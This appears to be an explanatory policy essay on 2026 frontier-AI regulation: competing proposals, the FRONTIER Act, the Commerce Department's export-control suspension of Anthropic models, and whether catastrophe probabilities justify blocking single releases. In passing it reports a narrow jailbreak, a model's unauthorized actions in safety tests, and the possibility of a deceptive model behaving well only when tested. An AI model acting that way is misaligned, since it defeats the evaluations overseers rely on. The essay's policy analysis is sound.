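If the agency can't use its own judgment, the result depends heavily on the evaluator. Anthropic worries that companies will choose the least demanding one. Suppose each of three evaluators has an independent 50 percent chance of judging a borderline model too dangerous. If the agency assigns one at random, the model has a 50 percent chance of failing. If the company can find out in advance who would pass it, the model fails only if all three would fail it, and the chance of that is 12.5 percent. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones in high-stakes cases.

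The framework would give evaluators access to a developer's most capable models and generally leave the evaluators free to publish. METR was assured of neither when it reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. An agency might therefore have objected to that review under a law like the one Anthropic proposed.

The duties that the framework would place on a developer don't depend on any probability of catastrophe. They would apply only if someone found "significant risk" in that developer's models, and the framework doesn't define "significant risk" with a number.

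### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published eight days before Anthropic's framework, proposes requiring an evaluation before every release of a highly capable new model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would test the model and its safeguards and recommend improvements. The developer, not CAISI, would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

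This is a premarket burden because the developer must wait, but the evaluation's result can't stop the release. If CAISI found a model dangerous, the company could publish the finding, disagree with it and release the model anyway. The main deterrents would be bad publicity and possible lawsuits. An evaluation that can't block release is consistent with Altman's opposition in 2025 to required government approval.

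The wait would also be limited, because the developer could release the model without penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline for lack of staff or equipment. Underfunding CAISI would therefore reduce scrutiny without lengthening delays. OpenAI, however, wants the requirement to begin only once CAISI has enough expertise. It also wants to bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not gone through a recognized evaluation, which would give companies that want government customers a reason to cooperate.

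A critique with almost the same name, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), argues that the obligations OpenAI lists have to be met in sequence and depend on prerequisites the list doesn't state. That seems right, because an evaluation before release is worth little until somebody has developed good tests and hired people to run them, and the proposal sets no deadline for this.

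OpenAI proposes a federal system based on California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Its proposal lists cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and AI that improves itself as the main concerns, but gives no probability for any of them. OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks. Anthropic opposes this unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework.

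### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would turn some of these ideas into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on July 23 with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) reports that the sponsors took it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its requirements increase with the developer's size.

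| Developer | Size over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department |
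| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also hire a licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months |

A company must meet both the revenue and the spending test, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion on a frontier model but had no revenue would have only the duties in the first row. Anthropic's framework would cover that laboratory in full if it spent more than $1 billion a year. The bill lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, although Anthropic thinks the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

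The licensed verifier judges whether a developer's precautions are adequate. Under the bill, they are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. In symbols, the risk is acceptable if

B > p × L

where B is the model's expected benefit, p is the chance that the model causes a catastrophe despite the precautions, and L is the harm that the catastrophe would do. With invented numbers, a model with an expected benefit of $50 billion would be acceptable if it had up to a 5 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. That is a surprisingly permissive standard for a single product, though a verifier might well give deaths a higher value than this example does.

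The bill gives a formal role to the probability that the model under review will cause a catastrophe. Using Amodei's 25 percent for p would attribute the whole industry's risk to one model. The harm can also be much smaller than anything a p(doom) refers to, since the bill uses the same harm thresholds as SB 53.

A bad assessment would not stop a release. The developer would have to respond to the verifier's recommendations, but the bill's penalties are for offenses such as withholding access or failing to report. Only the Secretary of Commerce could block a model, through an emergency order suspending its development, release or internal use. To issue a final order, the Secretary would have to find that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" and give the facts and reasons in writing. The order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Disobeying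 the order could cost a company $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could lead to ten years in prison.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is present or impending, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a disaster. Read literally, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster doesn't have to be near. The bill sets no minimum probability. However, the Secretary's order must name the model and describe what the developer is doing that creates the risk, so a forecast about AI in general would not be enough.

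### Amodei's principles in November

Amodei asked for more in his second essay on slowing AI development, published on November 30. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) summarizes the principles he wants in federal legislation. Companies would assess the risks every time they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would have to test each frontier model, and embedded evaluators would get roughly the same access as employees. The legislation would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

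The government could block internal training and use as well as commercial releases. This goes well beyond Anthropic's June framework, which would have let an agency forbid or restrict deployment. Amodei may have been responding to the summer's break-ins, which happened before any decision about release.

The trigger also changed. In June, Anthropic suggested, among other safeguards, stopping the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. In November, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public", under a process that prevents "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Until a law or an agency defined "unacceptable", the word could cover almost any level of risk.

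His speed limit, by contrast, would not require a finding that any model is dangerous. One version is a waiting period during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. This class-wide rule would cover every such model, but a company could still sell the model during the wait. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day waiting period. It also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted the delay.

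Amodei argues that voluntary measures like these can't be enough, since "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. This is a good argument for making rules binding on everyone, but not for any particular level of strictness. He described the principles as an early outline, so there is no legislative text to compare with the FRONTIER Act.

| | Who can block a release | On what grounds | Status in early December 2026 |
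|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Nobody | None | In force in California |
| Anthropic's framework | A government agency, perhaps only through a court | A procedural failure, or an assessment that finds significant catastrophic risk | Proposal |
| OpenAI's proposal | Nobody, though the developer must wait for an evaluation or a deadline | None | Proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk from a named model | Introduced in July, not passed |
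| Amodei's November principles | The government | Unacceptable risk to the public | Outline |

Congress has made little progress on any of the federal ideas. In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still asking for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act. After the Hugging Face incident, he also wanted to add language to the bill on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

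If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and their leaders have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might now be willing to work with Democrats.

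### The government's intervention in June

The federal government has already kept frontier models off the market without any of these laws. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Amodei welcomed the order as a small step toward a greater role for government.

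On June 12, two days after Anthropic published its framework, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter about its newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a license to give any foreign person access to the models, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. The government had never applied export controls to AI models in this way. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, presumably because it had no practical way to check each user's nationality.

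The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out at the time. Anthropic says the letter cited national security authorities. Most of what is known about the evidence also comes from the company. Its *Statement on US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials gave it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The technique was narrow and essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws.

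Anthropic then examined a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It concluded that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the abilities shown in the report, and that people who defend computer systems used them every day. If this argument about marginal risk is correct, withdrawing the two models took little away from attackers, who could have used another model. But Anthropic was not certain that the government had relied on this report. Mythos 5 was also Anthropic's most capable public model, so officials may have worried that a technique that exposed modest abilities in this case could expose much greater ones in another.

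Anthropic's argument would not fully hold under the FRONTIER Act. The Act excludes harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a foundation model, the kind of general AI system that products like ChatGPT run on. A developer could not use that exclusion merely because a rival's model gave the same answer.

Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and other outsiders tried to break Fable 5's safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive*. This is consistent with the government's concern, because a model can resist every general attack and still have a narrow weakness. Anthropic objected that if a narrow weakness were enough to recall a model, companies would essentially have to stop releasing new ones. It has an obvious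 interest in saying so, but the objection is plausible, since a determined tester can usually find some way around a model's safeguards.

The administration described the dispute differently. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the vulnerabilities and said its unwillingness to address them had destroyed trust. If that is accurate, the order depended on how the company had behaved as well as on what its model could do. That behavior could be a legitimate concern, because safeguards work only if somebody repairs them, but an outsider can't judge it without knowing what the officials asked for and how Anthropic replied.

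Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

The restrictions ended in two steps. In late June the department let approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that a controlled product reaches people who are not supposed to have it, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had decided that the safeguards were appropriate. Anthropic had also promised to work with the government on release protocols, a commitment that the department's letter did not explain, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

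On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited an evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models. The word "now" suggests something had changed since June 12, but he didn't explain what. Anthropic began restoring access on July 1, 19 days after the order.

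Officials publicly cited national security, a weakness in the safeguards, Anthropic's conduct and who might get hold of the models. They did not cite anyone's probability of catastrophe or publish a finding about either model that an outsider could check. Mythos 5's unauthorized actions in the British institute's tests might have provided some of the missing evidence, but the institute didn't report them until August.

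Either Anthropic's framework or the FRONTIER Act would have required more explanation, though the bill might not have changed the result. The bill would let the Secretary issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination", before completing any technical assessment. The order could last up to 45 days, more than twice as long as the two models were unavailable. The company could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence, but the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. Courts could intervene before a final order only on constitutional grounds. This procedure would be the government's only way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but officials might avoid it by giving a different reason, such as ordinary export control.

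Under the strictest version of Anthropic's framework, the agency would have needed a procedural violation, or an assessment that found a significant risk of catastrophe, before it could act. Its own opinion of a jailbreak would not have been enough. This requirement would have protected Anthropic in June, but it would also stop a government from acting quickly on a genuine but secret warning about a model.

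There have been other interventions. In August, ARI wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases based on unspecified criteria. OpenAI had initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and an October analysis in Lawfare called the arrangement a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose information about its testing framework. Developers therefore face a premarket burden that is formally voluntary, and the public doesn't know what evidence is enough to hold up or clear a model.

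## Whether an industry-wide figure can justify a burden on one release

None of the officials who held up AI models in 2026 publicly cited a probability of catastrophe, but much of the public argument for strict rules starts with one. After Hubinger's post, Axios wrote that almost nobody would tolerate a 10 percent risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Coxon had made a similar comparison in a line that Scribner quoted: "No other human activity poses this level of danger." The argument has three steps:

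1. The people who build AI put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent.
2. No other industry may impose such a large risk on the public.
3. Each developer should therefore have to prove that a model is safe before releasing it.

The conclusion may be right, but it doesn't follow from the first two steps alone. The percentages cover everything the industry will build, while the conclusion is about a single model. Somebody will almost certainly crash a car tomorrow, but that is no reason to expect any particular driver to crash.

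### Russell, Tegmark and "affirmative safety"

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, avoids this gap by proposing a fixed limit. According to Koch in *Germansplaining*, he thinks a developer should have to show before deployment that the risk of losing control is below a strictly defined threshold. Russell derived a threshold from nuclear power in an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. If an acceptable chance of a meltdown is one in ten million per year, he said, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. NDTV reports that he has also asked governments to set a separate limit for each type of consequence.

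Russell told Whitworth that AI systems were "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". By Koch's account, Russell later said the industry was off by a factor of ten million. Both statements are consistent with a 10 percent chance of extinction and a limit of one in 100 million per year. Dividing the 10 percent by the limit gives ten million, but this compares a total risk with a yearly limit. If the 10 percent is spread over a decade, the yearly risk is about a million times the limit, and if it is spread over a century, about 100,000 times. How far the risk exceeds the limit therefore depends on a time horizon that most of the leaders never gave.

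However, Russell doesn't need their percentages to be accurate. In testimony from December 2025, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said he couldn't tell where the widely quoted estimates came from. He argued that nothing these leaders say gives reason to believe the risk is close to one in 100 million per year, which he compared to the background risk from asteroids. This is much better than the three-step argument. It holds even if the estimates are unreliable, because an unreliable estimate can't show that the risk is tiny either.

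The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. The term is named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who later said he had approved the first nuclear test in 1945 after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million that it would ignite the atmosphere. Tegmark hoped that several companies calculating the constant together would create the political will for global safety rules. He put the chance that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90 percent. That figure assumes such an AI exists, so it doesn't describe any model now on the market.

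In The Cognitive Revolution's debate *Superintelligence*, Tegmark explained how such rules might work. A company would measure its system's harms and benefits and present the results to independent experts, much as drug makers present clinical trials. The experts would reject the system until the company made a convincing case that it would stay under control.

The most detailed proposal is *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024), which mentions Amodei's 10 to 25 percent in its opening paragraph. It proposes that regulators set a limit for each category of risk and that developers show their activities stay below it. The evidence would include how a model behaves in tests, what researchers can learn about its internal workings, how the developer trained it, and whether the company has good security and emergency plans. The paper's example of an acceptable limit for widespread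 loss of control is 1 in 100,000.

They don't say what period that limit covers, or whether it applies to a developer's whole program or to each model. If it applied to each of ten developers every year, the industry could impose a total risk of about 1 percent over a century. If it applied to each of 100 releases, the total would be 0.1 percent. The numbers are only illustrations, but a real law would have to specify the period and what the limit applies to.

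AI leaders' estimates help explain why a limit on risk matters, but neither Russell's limit nor the one in *Affirmative safety* depends on them. If Amodei lowered his estimate to 5 percent, Russell would still want developers to show that the risk was below one in 100 million.

### Dividing 25 percent among releases

Anyone who applies an industry-wide figure to a single model has to decide how much of the risk to attribute to that model. If the whole 25 percent comes from the next 100 releases and each is equally dangerous, the formula used earlier for generations of models becomes 25% = 1 − (1 − h)^100, and the risk h from each release is about 0.29 percent, or 1 in 350.

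An even division is unlikely to be right, because Hubinger, and probably Amodei, expect most of the danger to come from systems much more capable than present ones. The second row below instead places nine-tenths of the danger in the last ten releases. The calculation uses cumulative hazard because, unlike probabilities, it can simply be added across releases. A total probability of 25% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(1 − 0.25), or about 0.288. The last ten releases together account for 0.259 and the first ninety for 0.029.

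| How the danger is spread over 100 releases | Risk from each of the safer releases | Risk from each of the most dangerous releases |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 0.29% | 0.29% |
| Nine-tenths in the last ten | 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 99 percent in a single release | 0.003% | 24.8% |

Every row adds up to the same 25 percent, but the risk from a particular release could be 0.003 percent or more than 8,000 times that. Someone who knows only the total can't tell which row is right or where the next model belongs in it.

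The number of releases is also arbitrary. With 1,000 releases instead of 100, the even share falls to 0.03 percent. Anthropic alone released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026, and it isn't obvious whether to count these as three releases or one. A company that split a large upgrade into ten small ones would cut each release's share to about a tenth without making anyone safer.

These shares are probably still too high, because they are calculated as if all of the danger came from releases, but the break-ins of July 2026 happened during testing. If only half of the danger came from releases, the even share would be 0.14 percent.

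But a small share is not necessarily acceptable. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, the mathematician Olle Häggström asked what chance of ending human civilization would be tolerable for that one release, in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025). He discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had said he would accept up to a 2 percent risk of extinction from continued AI development, partly because advanced AI might protect humanity from other dangers.

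Häggström warns against applying such a tolerance to each release. If a 2 percent risk were acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and for every rival's model too, and after 35 such releases humanity would more likely than not be extinct. To keep the total risk from 100 releases below 2 percent, each release's risk would have to stay below about 0.02 percent. Even the first ninety releases in the table's second row would each slightly exceed that limit.

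### Tolerances in other industries

A risk of 1 in 350 seems clearly too high by the safety limits of other industries. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, cites the American limits for aircraft and reactors.

| Activity | Risk | Counted per | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying an aircraft | Below 1 in 100,000 | Flight hour | Fatality |
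| Running a nuclear reactor | Below 1 in 10,000 | Reactor per year | Damage to the core |
| The 1945 nuclear test, by Compton's account | Slightly less than 1 in 3 million | Test | Runaway fusion reaction |
| AI, under Russell's proposed limit | Below 1 in 100 million | Year, for the whole world | Extinction |
| AI, dividing Amodei's figure evenly | 1 in 350 | Release | Things go "really, really badly" |

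The units differ because the activities expose people to danger in different ways. Regulators count hours for aircraft, which endanger their passengers while they fly, and years for reactors, which run almost continuously for decades. An AI model has no obvious equivalent unit, because millions of people may use one release for months, and the danger may depend on how many use it, what they use it for and how much access they give it.

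Converting the units changes the comparison. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year at exactly the cited limit has about a 3 percent chance of a fatality each year, ten times the even share for an AI release. Real airliners are much safer than this, so the limit is a poor guide to what passengers would accept. If each of the world's roughly 400 reactors were exactly at its limit, the chance of core damage in at least one would be about 4 percent a year and 63 percent over 25 years.

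The claim that no other industry may impose a 25 percent chance of disaster is therefore not quite true. Aviation and nuclear power can stay within their limits and still be likely to have a serious accident eventually. AI differs in how bad an accident could be. Core damage may kill nobody if the reactor building contains the radiation, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill billions of people.

This strengthens the argument for a strict limit but doesn't show how strict the limit should be. Over a century, Russell's limit would allow a total extinction risk of one in a million, and Aaronson's 2 percent is 20,000 times as high. Much of that difference comes from their different views of what humanity would gain by accepting the risk, and the rules for reactors can't resolve that disagreement.

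Comparisons can also go wrong when two limits seem to use the same unit. Wasil and colleagues write that nuclear plants must keep the risk of fatalities from reactor accidents below 0.1 percent, which they define in a footnote as 0.1 percent of certain other risks that Americans face. If someone's other risk of dying in an accident were 1 in 2,000 a year, the limit would be 1 in 2 million a year. A reader who compared 0.1 percent with the 0.29 percent share would wrongly conclude that an AI release was only about three times too dangerous.

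A developer might also struggle to show that it had met a very strict limit. It would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure to establish with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 100,000 trials. For a limit of one in 100 million, it would need about 300 million. Even that many might not be enough. Häggström points out that no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and that a deceptive model could behave well only during testing.

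Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who debated Tegmark, observed that aviation regulators ask a manufacturer to show that parts such as turbine blades meet technical standards, not to prove that its plane will never crash. Tegmark replied that the government still cares about the overall failure rate, and that companies can decide how to achieve it. Both descriptions seem fair, but aviation regulation works because engineers understand how turbine blades fail, and nobody understands large AI models that well. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a safety case.

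If developers had to meet Russell's limit now, they would probably have to stop releasing frontier models, so his rule would initially work more like a moratorium than a safety test. Russell might be content with that, since he told Whitworth that safe superintelligence is possible but that the industry isn't on the path toward it.

### Rivals who would release anyway

A developer whose model the government wants to block can object that a rival would soon release a similar one. This is an argument about marginal risk:

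marginal risk = h − s × r

Here h is the risk from the release, s is the chance that a rival's release takes its place, and r is the risk from the rival's model. If h and r are both 0.29 percent and s is 80 percent, blocking the release removes only 0.06 percentage points of risk. If the rival is careless and its model is twice as dangerous, blocking the release increases total risk by 0.17 percentage points.

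AI executives apparently believe that rivals would take the place of any company that stopped on its own. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) quotes Russell's remark to the news agency AFP that the chief executives of the main companies all want to "disarm" but can't do so unilaterally, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. One chief executive, whom Russell wouldn't name, told him that only a government could stop the race, and that it probably wouldn't act until after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

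A low marginal risk is a good reason not to single out one company, but it is a weak argument against a rule that binds every developer. If the competing model has to pass the same test, s falls toward zero and the marginal risk approaches the whole of h. The argument also fails when every company makes it. Ten developers could each show that stopping their own release would change almost nothing, and the public would still face the combined risk from all ten.

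The reply depends on how many developers the rule covers. Suppose it covers developers responsible for 70 percent of the hazard and removes 40 percent of that share. A 25 percent chance of catastrophe then falls to about 19 percent. If a quarter of the removed hazard reappears because customers and researchers move to developers outside the rule, the chance falls only to about 20 percent. The rule would still help, though much less than a global one.

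China is the usual example of a rival outside American law. Russell told Whitworth that the worry about China is based on a false story, because Chinese companies already have to submit their AI systems to rigorous government testing. That weakens the claim that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked, but it doesn't show that China tests for loss of control.

Removing rivals could also be dangerous. Ball argued that researchers would have to build much of a superintelligent system to find out whether it was safe, and that under a ban only an officially approved group could do so. He feared that this group would become a monopoly, or even a global cartel of governments. His objection is much weaker against a testing rule, which would leave many companies competing to pass.

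### How much a rule would lower the risk

A high probability of catastrophe is a reason for a rule only if the rule would reduce that probability. According to a footnote on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, some people have a high p(doom) because they think the world mostly can't prevent a catastrophe, and others because they think it can but won't.

Suppose one person of each kind gives an all-in estimate of 25 percent, and both think adequate safety effort is 60 percent likely. Suppose also that a new rule would raise that likelihood to 80 percent. All these numbers are invented.

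| View | Risk with adequate effort | Risk without it | All-in estimate now | All-in estimate with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world can prevent catastrophe but may not | 5% | 55% | 25% | 15% |
| The world mostly can't prevent it | 23% | 28% | 25% | 24% |

The first person has a strong reason to support the rule, because effort makes a difference of 50 percentage points. For the second, effort makes a difference of only 5 points, so the rule does little good. The case for requiring effort depends on how much difference effort makes, not on the 25 percent they share. We also can't infer from the 25 percent whether a particular rule would produce the effort that matters. If the speaker expects Congress to pass the rule, the 25 percent may already take it into account.

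According to the same footnote, even a 5 percent chance of killing everyone is far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field immediately. That could be right if a shutdown would remove most of the risk and governments could enforce it, but both conditions need evidence beyond the 5 percent figure. Someone who thinks nobody can make superintelligence safe has little use for a test before release and should prefer a ban. Russell, who thinks it can be made safe, has more reason to want a requirement that developers could eventually satisfy.

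### The benzene decision

In 1980 the US Supreme Court considered what a regulator must show before imposing expensive precautions against a danger that nobody can measure exactly. The case was about benzene, a chemical in motor fuel and many solvents. Because studies had linked high exposures to leukemia, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the amount allowed in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1.

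OSHA had not found that exposure at 10 parts per million caused leukemia. Its policy for substances that cause cancer was to presume that no level was safe without clear proof, which in effect required companies to prove safety. Under that policy, OSHA then set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet.

The court struck down the new limit by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that the law required safe workplaces, not risk-free ones. OSHA first had to find that workers faced a significant risk and that the new limit would reduce it. OSHA had avoided that responsibility and exceeded its powers by making industry prove that a safe level existed.

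OSHA had evidence about high exposures and presumed that low exposures were dangerous too. People who argue from p(doom) reason in much the same way when they take fears that are mostly about future superintelligence and presume that the next model is dangerous. Either presumption could be correct, but each needs evidence about what the rule would cover, whether that is low exposures or the next model.

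The threshold for a significant risk was not especially high. Stevens thought that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of water was clearly insignificant, but that a reasonable person might consider a one in a thousand chance of dying from gasoline vapors significant. The even share of 1 in 350 would meet that threshold if evidence supported it, but dividing Amodei's 25 percent by an assumed number of releases would not establish it.

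OSHA might even have won with figures from the industry's side. One witness estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is 1 in 90,000 per worker each year, or about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career. OSHA could have argued that this risk was significant, but it rejected the estimate and relied on its general policy.

The decision also partly supports advocates of AI regulation. Stevens wrote that OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty. It could rely on "a body of reputable scientific thought" and make cautious assumptions that risked protecting workers too much. It could also require monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed to less than the permitted level, to check whether the limit was right. By analogy, a regulator might test AI models it had no reason to think dangerous, to check whether its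 assumptions about them were correct.

The court also did not require a separate finding for every factory. A finding about a class of workplaces could support a rule for the whole class, so a finding about frontier models in general might support a rule for all of them.

But the court was interpreting one statute, so its decision doesn't prevent Congress from adopting Russell's proposal. Stevens noted that Congress had sometimes required companies to prove that toxic substances were safe. Only two other justices joined the part of his opinion that required OSHA to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. The case is most relevant to a law that requires an agency to make AI safe without specifying who has to prove what. A court might then expect the agency to show a significant risk before it regulates.

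### Testing every model and blocking one

The three-step argument works if we add the premise that nobody can reliably tell in advance which release will be dangerous. Airports search every passenger because they can't reliably tell in advance who is carrying a bomb, even though almost nobody is. The overall threat justifies the search, but keeping a particular passenger off the plane requires something found in the search or known about that passenger.

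A calculation shows why the same probability can justify testing a model but not blocking it. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, Ball's example in the debate of the damages from an AI-assisted pandemic. Testing the model costs $100 million, including the delay, and removes a tenth of its risk. Blocking it removes all of its risk but costs the public $100 billion in lost benefits. The other costs and benefits are invented, and the calculation ignores rivals.

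| Risk from the release | Expected harm that testing prevents | Expected harm that blocking prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | $290 million | $2.9 billion |
| 0.03% | $3.2 billion | $32 billion |
| 0.29% | $29 billion | $290 billion |
| 2.6% | $260 billion | $2.6 trillion |

Testing is worthwhile in every row, and would still be worthwhile if the total risk were the tournament forecasters' 0.38 percent, spread evenly over 100 releases. Blocking is worthwhile only in the last two rows. A legislator can therefore require testing for every model without knowing which row each belongs in, but an official needs to know a model's row before deciding whether to block it.

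The case for testing depends on how much risk the tests remove. If they removed only a hundredth of it, they wouldn't be worth their cost in the first row. Ball also argued that a licensing system could cost much more than the tests themselves. AI affects so many industries that established businesses and professions would press the regulator to consider job losses and other disruption, and could use the regulator to stop competitors. A law that covered only specified catastrophic harms would reduce this danger, though later legislators could broaden it.

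Lawsuits are a poor substitute for testing. Ball generally prefers to let courts deal with harm after it happens and develop standards from experience, but he conceded that this works badly for extreme risks. Damages of $100 trillion would bankrupt any AI company and leave most victims uncompensated, and nobody could sue after human extinction. This is a reason to impose some burden before release, even if the probability of catastrophe is small.

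People can also support a class-wide rule without accepting a high p(doom). When the debate's host asked Ball for his, he said 0.01 percent, and he later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot. He had opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 because he wasn't convinced that the models of the time were leading to serious biological or cyber dangers. Then OpenAI released o1, which reasoned through problems before answering and did much better at hacking, mathematics and biology. Ball concluded from this one model's abilities that the risk had risen, and the following year he supported SB 53, a narrower bill that applied to all frontier models.

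A requirement to prove safety is closer to blocking than to testing, because an inconclusive result keeps the model off the market. In the example above, it would cost $100 billion for every model whose developer couldn't supply the proof. An industry-wide figure could justify this only with some further reason to think the next few models are among the dangerous ones. Christiano's 15 percent within three years is more relevant here than Amodei's 25 percent, because it covers a set period. If developers released 30 frontier models in those three years and the risk were spread evenly among them, each would carry a risk of about 0.54 percent. But Christiano is worried about AI that automates research, which companies can use without releasing it.

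The industry-wide figure can at most be a starting point for a decision about a specific model. If a test flags 90 percent of models that would cause a catastrophe and 5 percent of those that wouldn't, a flag multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 18.

| Risk before the test | Risk if the test flags the model | Risk if the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.6% | 0.003% |
| 0.29% | 4.9% | 0.03% |
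| 2.6% | 32% | 0.3% |

A flag would be serious in any of these rows, and an official who blocked the model could cite the test. Without a test or other evidence about the model, the official would have only the first column, which comes from an assumption about how to divide someone else's estimate.

A federal judge has refused to let an expert present other people's extinction probabilities to a jury. Russell was an expert witness for Musk, who sued over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) allowed him to testify that AI presents substantial risks unless more is invested in understanding and controlling it, and that companies have strong incentives to pursue it anyway. But the judge excluded his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic if not adequately addressed. He had supported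 that opinion with others' probabilities, which he had not adopted as his own, and she ruled that an expert can't merely repeat what others have said. She also thought the unsupported numbers could unfairly prejudice the jury.

Congress doesn't have to follow the rules of evidence for jury trials, so it could still consider the leaders' figures when deciding whether to require tests. A company suing to overturn an order against its model would have a stronger objection to the figures, because none of the leaders derived theirs from that model. During the trial, the same judge said that a federal court might one day hear a case about AI's safety risks, according to Fortune (2026). In a case about a blocked release, the most useful witness would be someone who had examined the model.
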